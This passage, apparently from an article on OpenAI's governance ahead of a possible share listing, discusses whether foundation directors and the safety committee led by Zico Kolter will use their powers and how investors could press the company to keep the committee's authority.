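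The people who hold these powers may be reluctant to use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make him less reluctant.

Investors can influence these arrangements before they own shares. Fortune quoted a prediction in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price. Nobody has reported such a request. If OpenAI makes one, investors could tell the company and its banks that they will buy shares in the offering only if the safety committee keeps its power. The Council of Institutional Investors tried to win better terms from SpaceX before its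 listing, but the 3% threshold stayed. The threat would therefore need to come from investors whose money OpenAI cannot easily replace.
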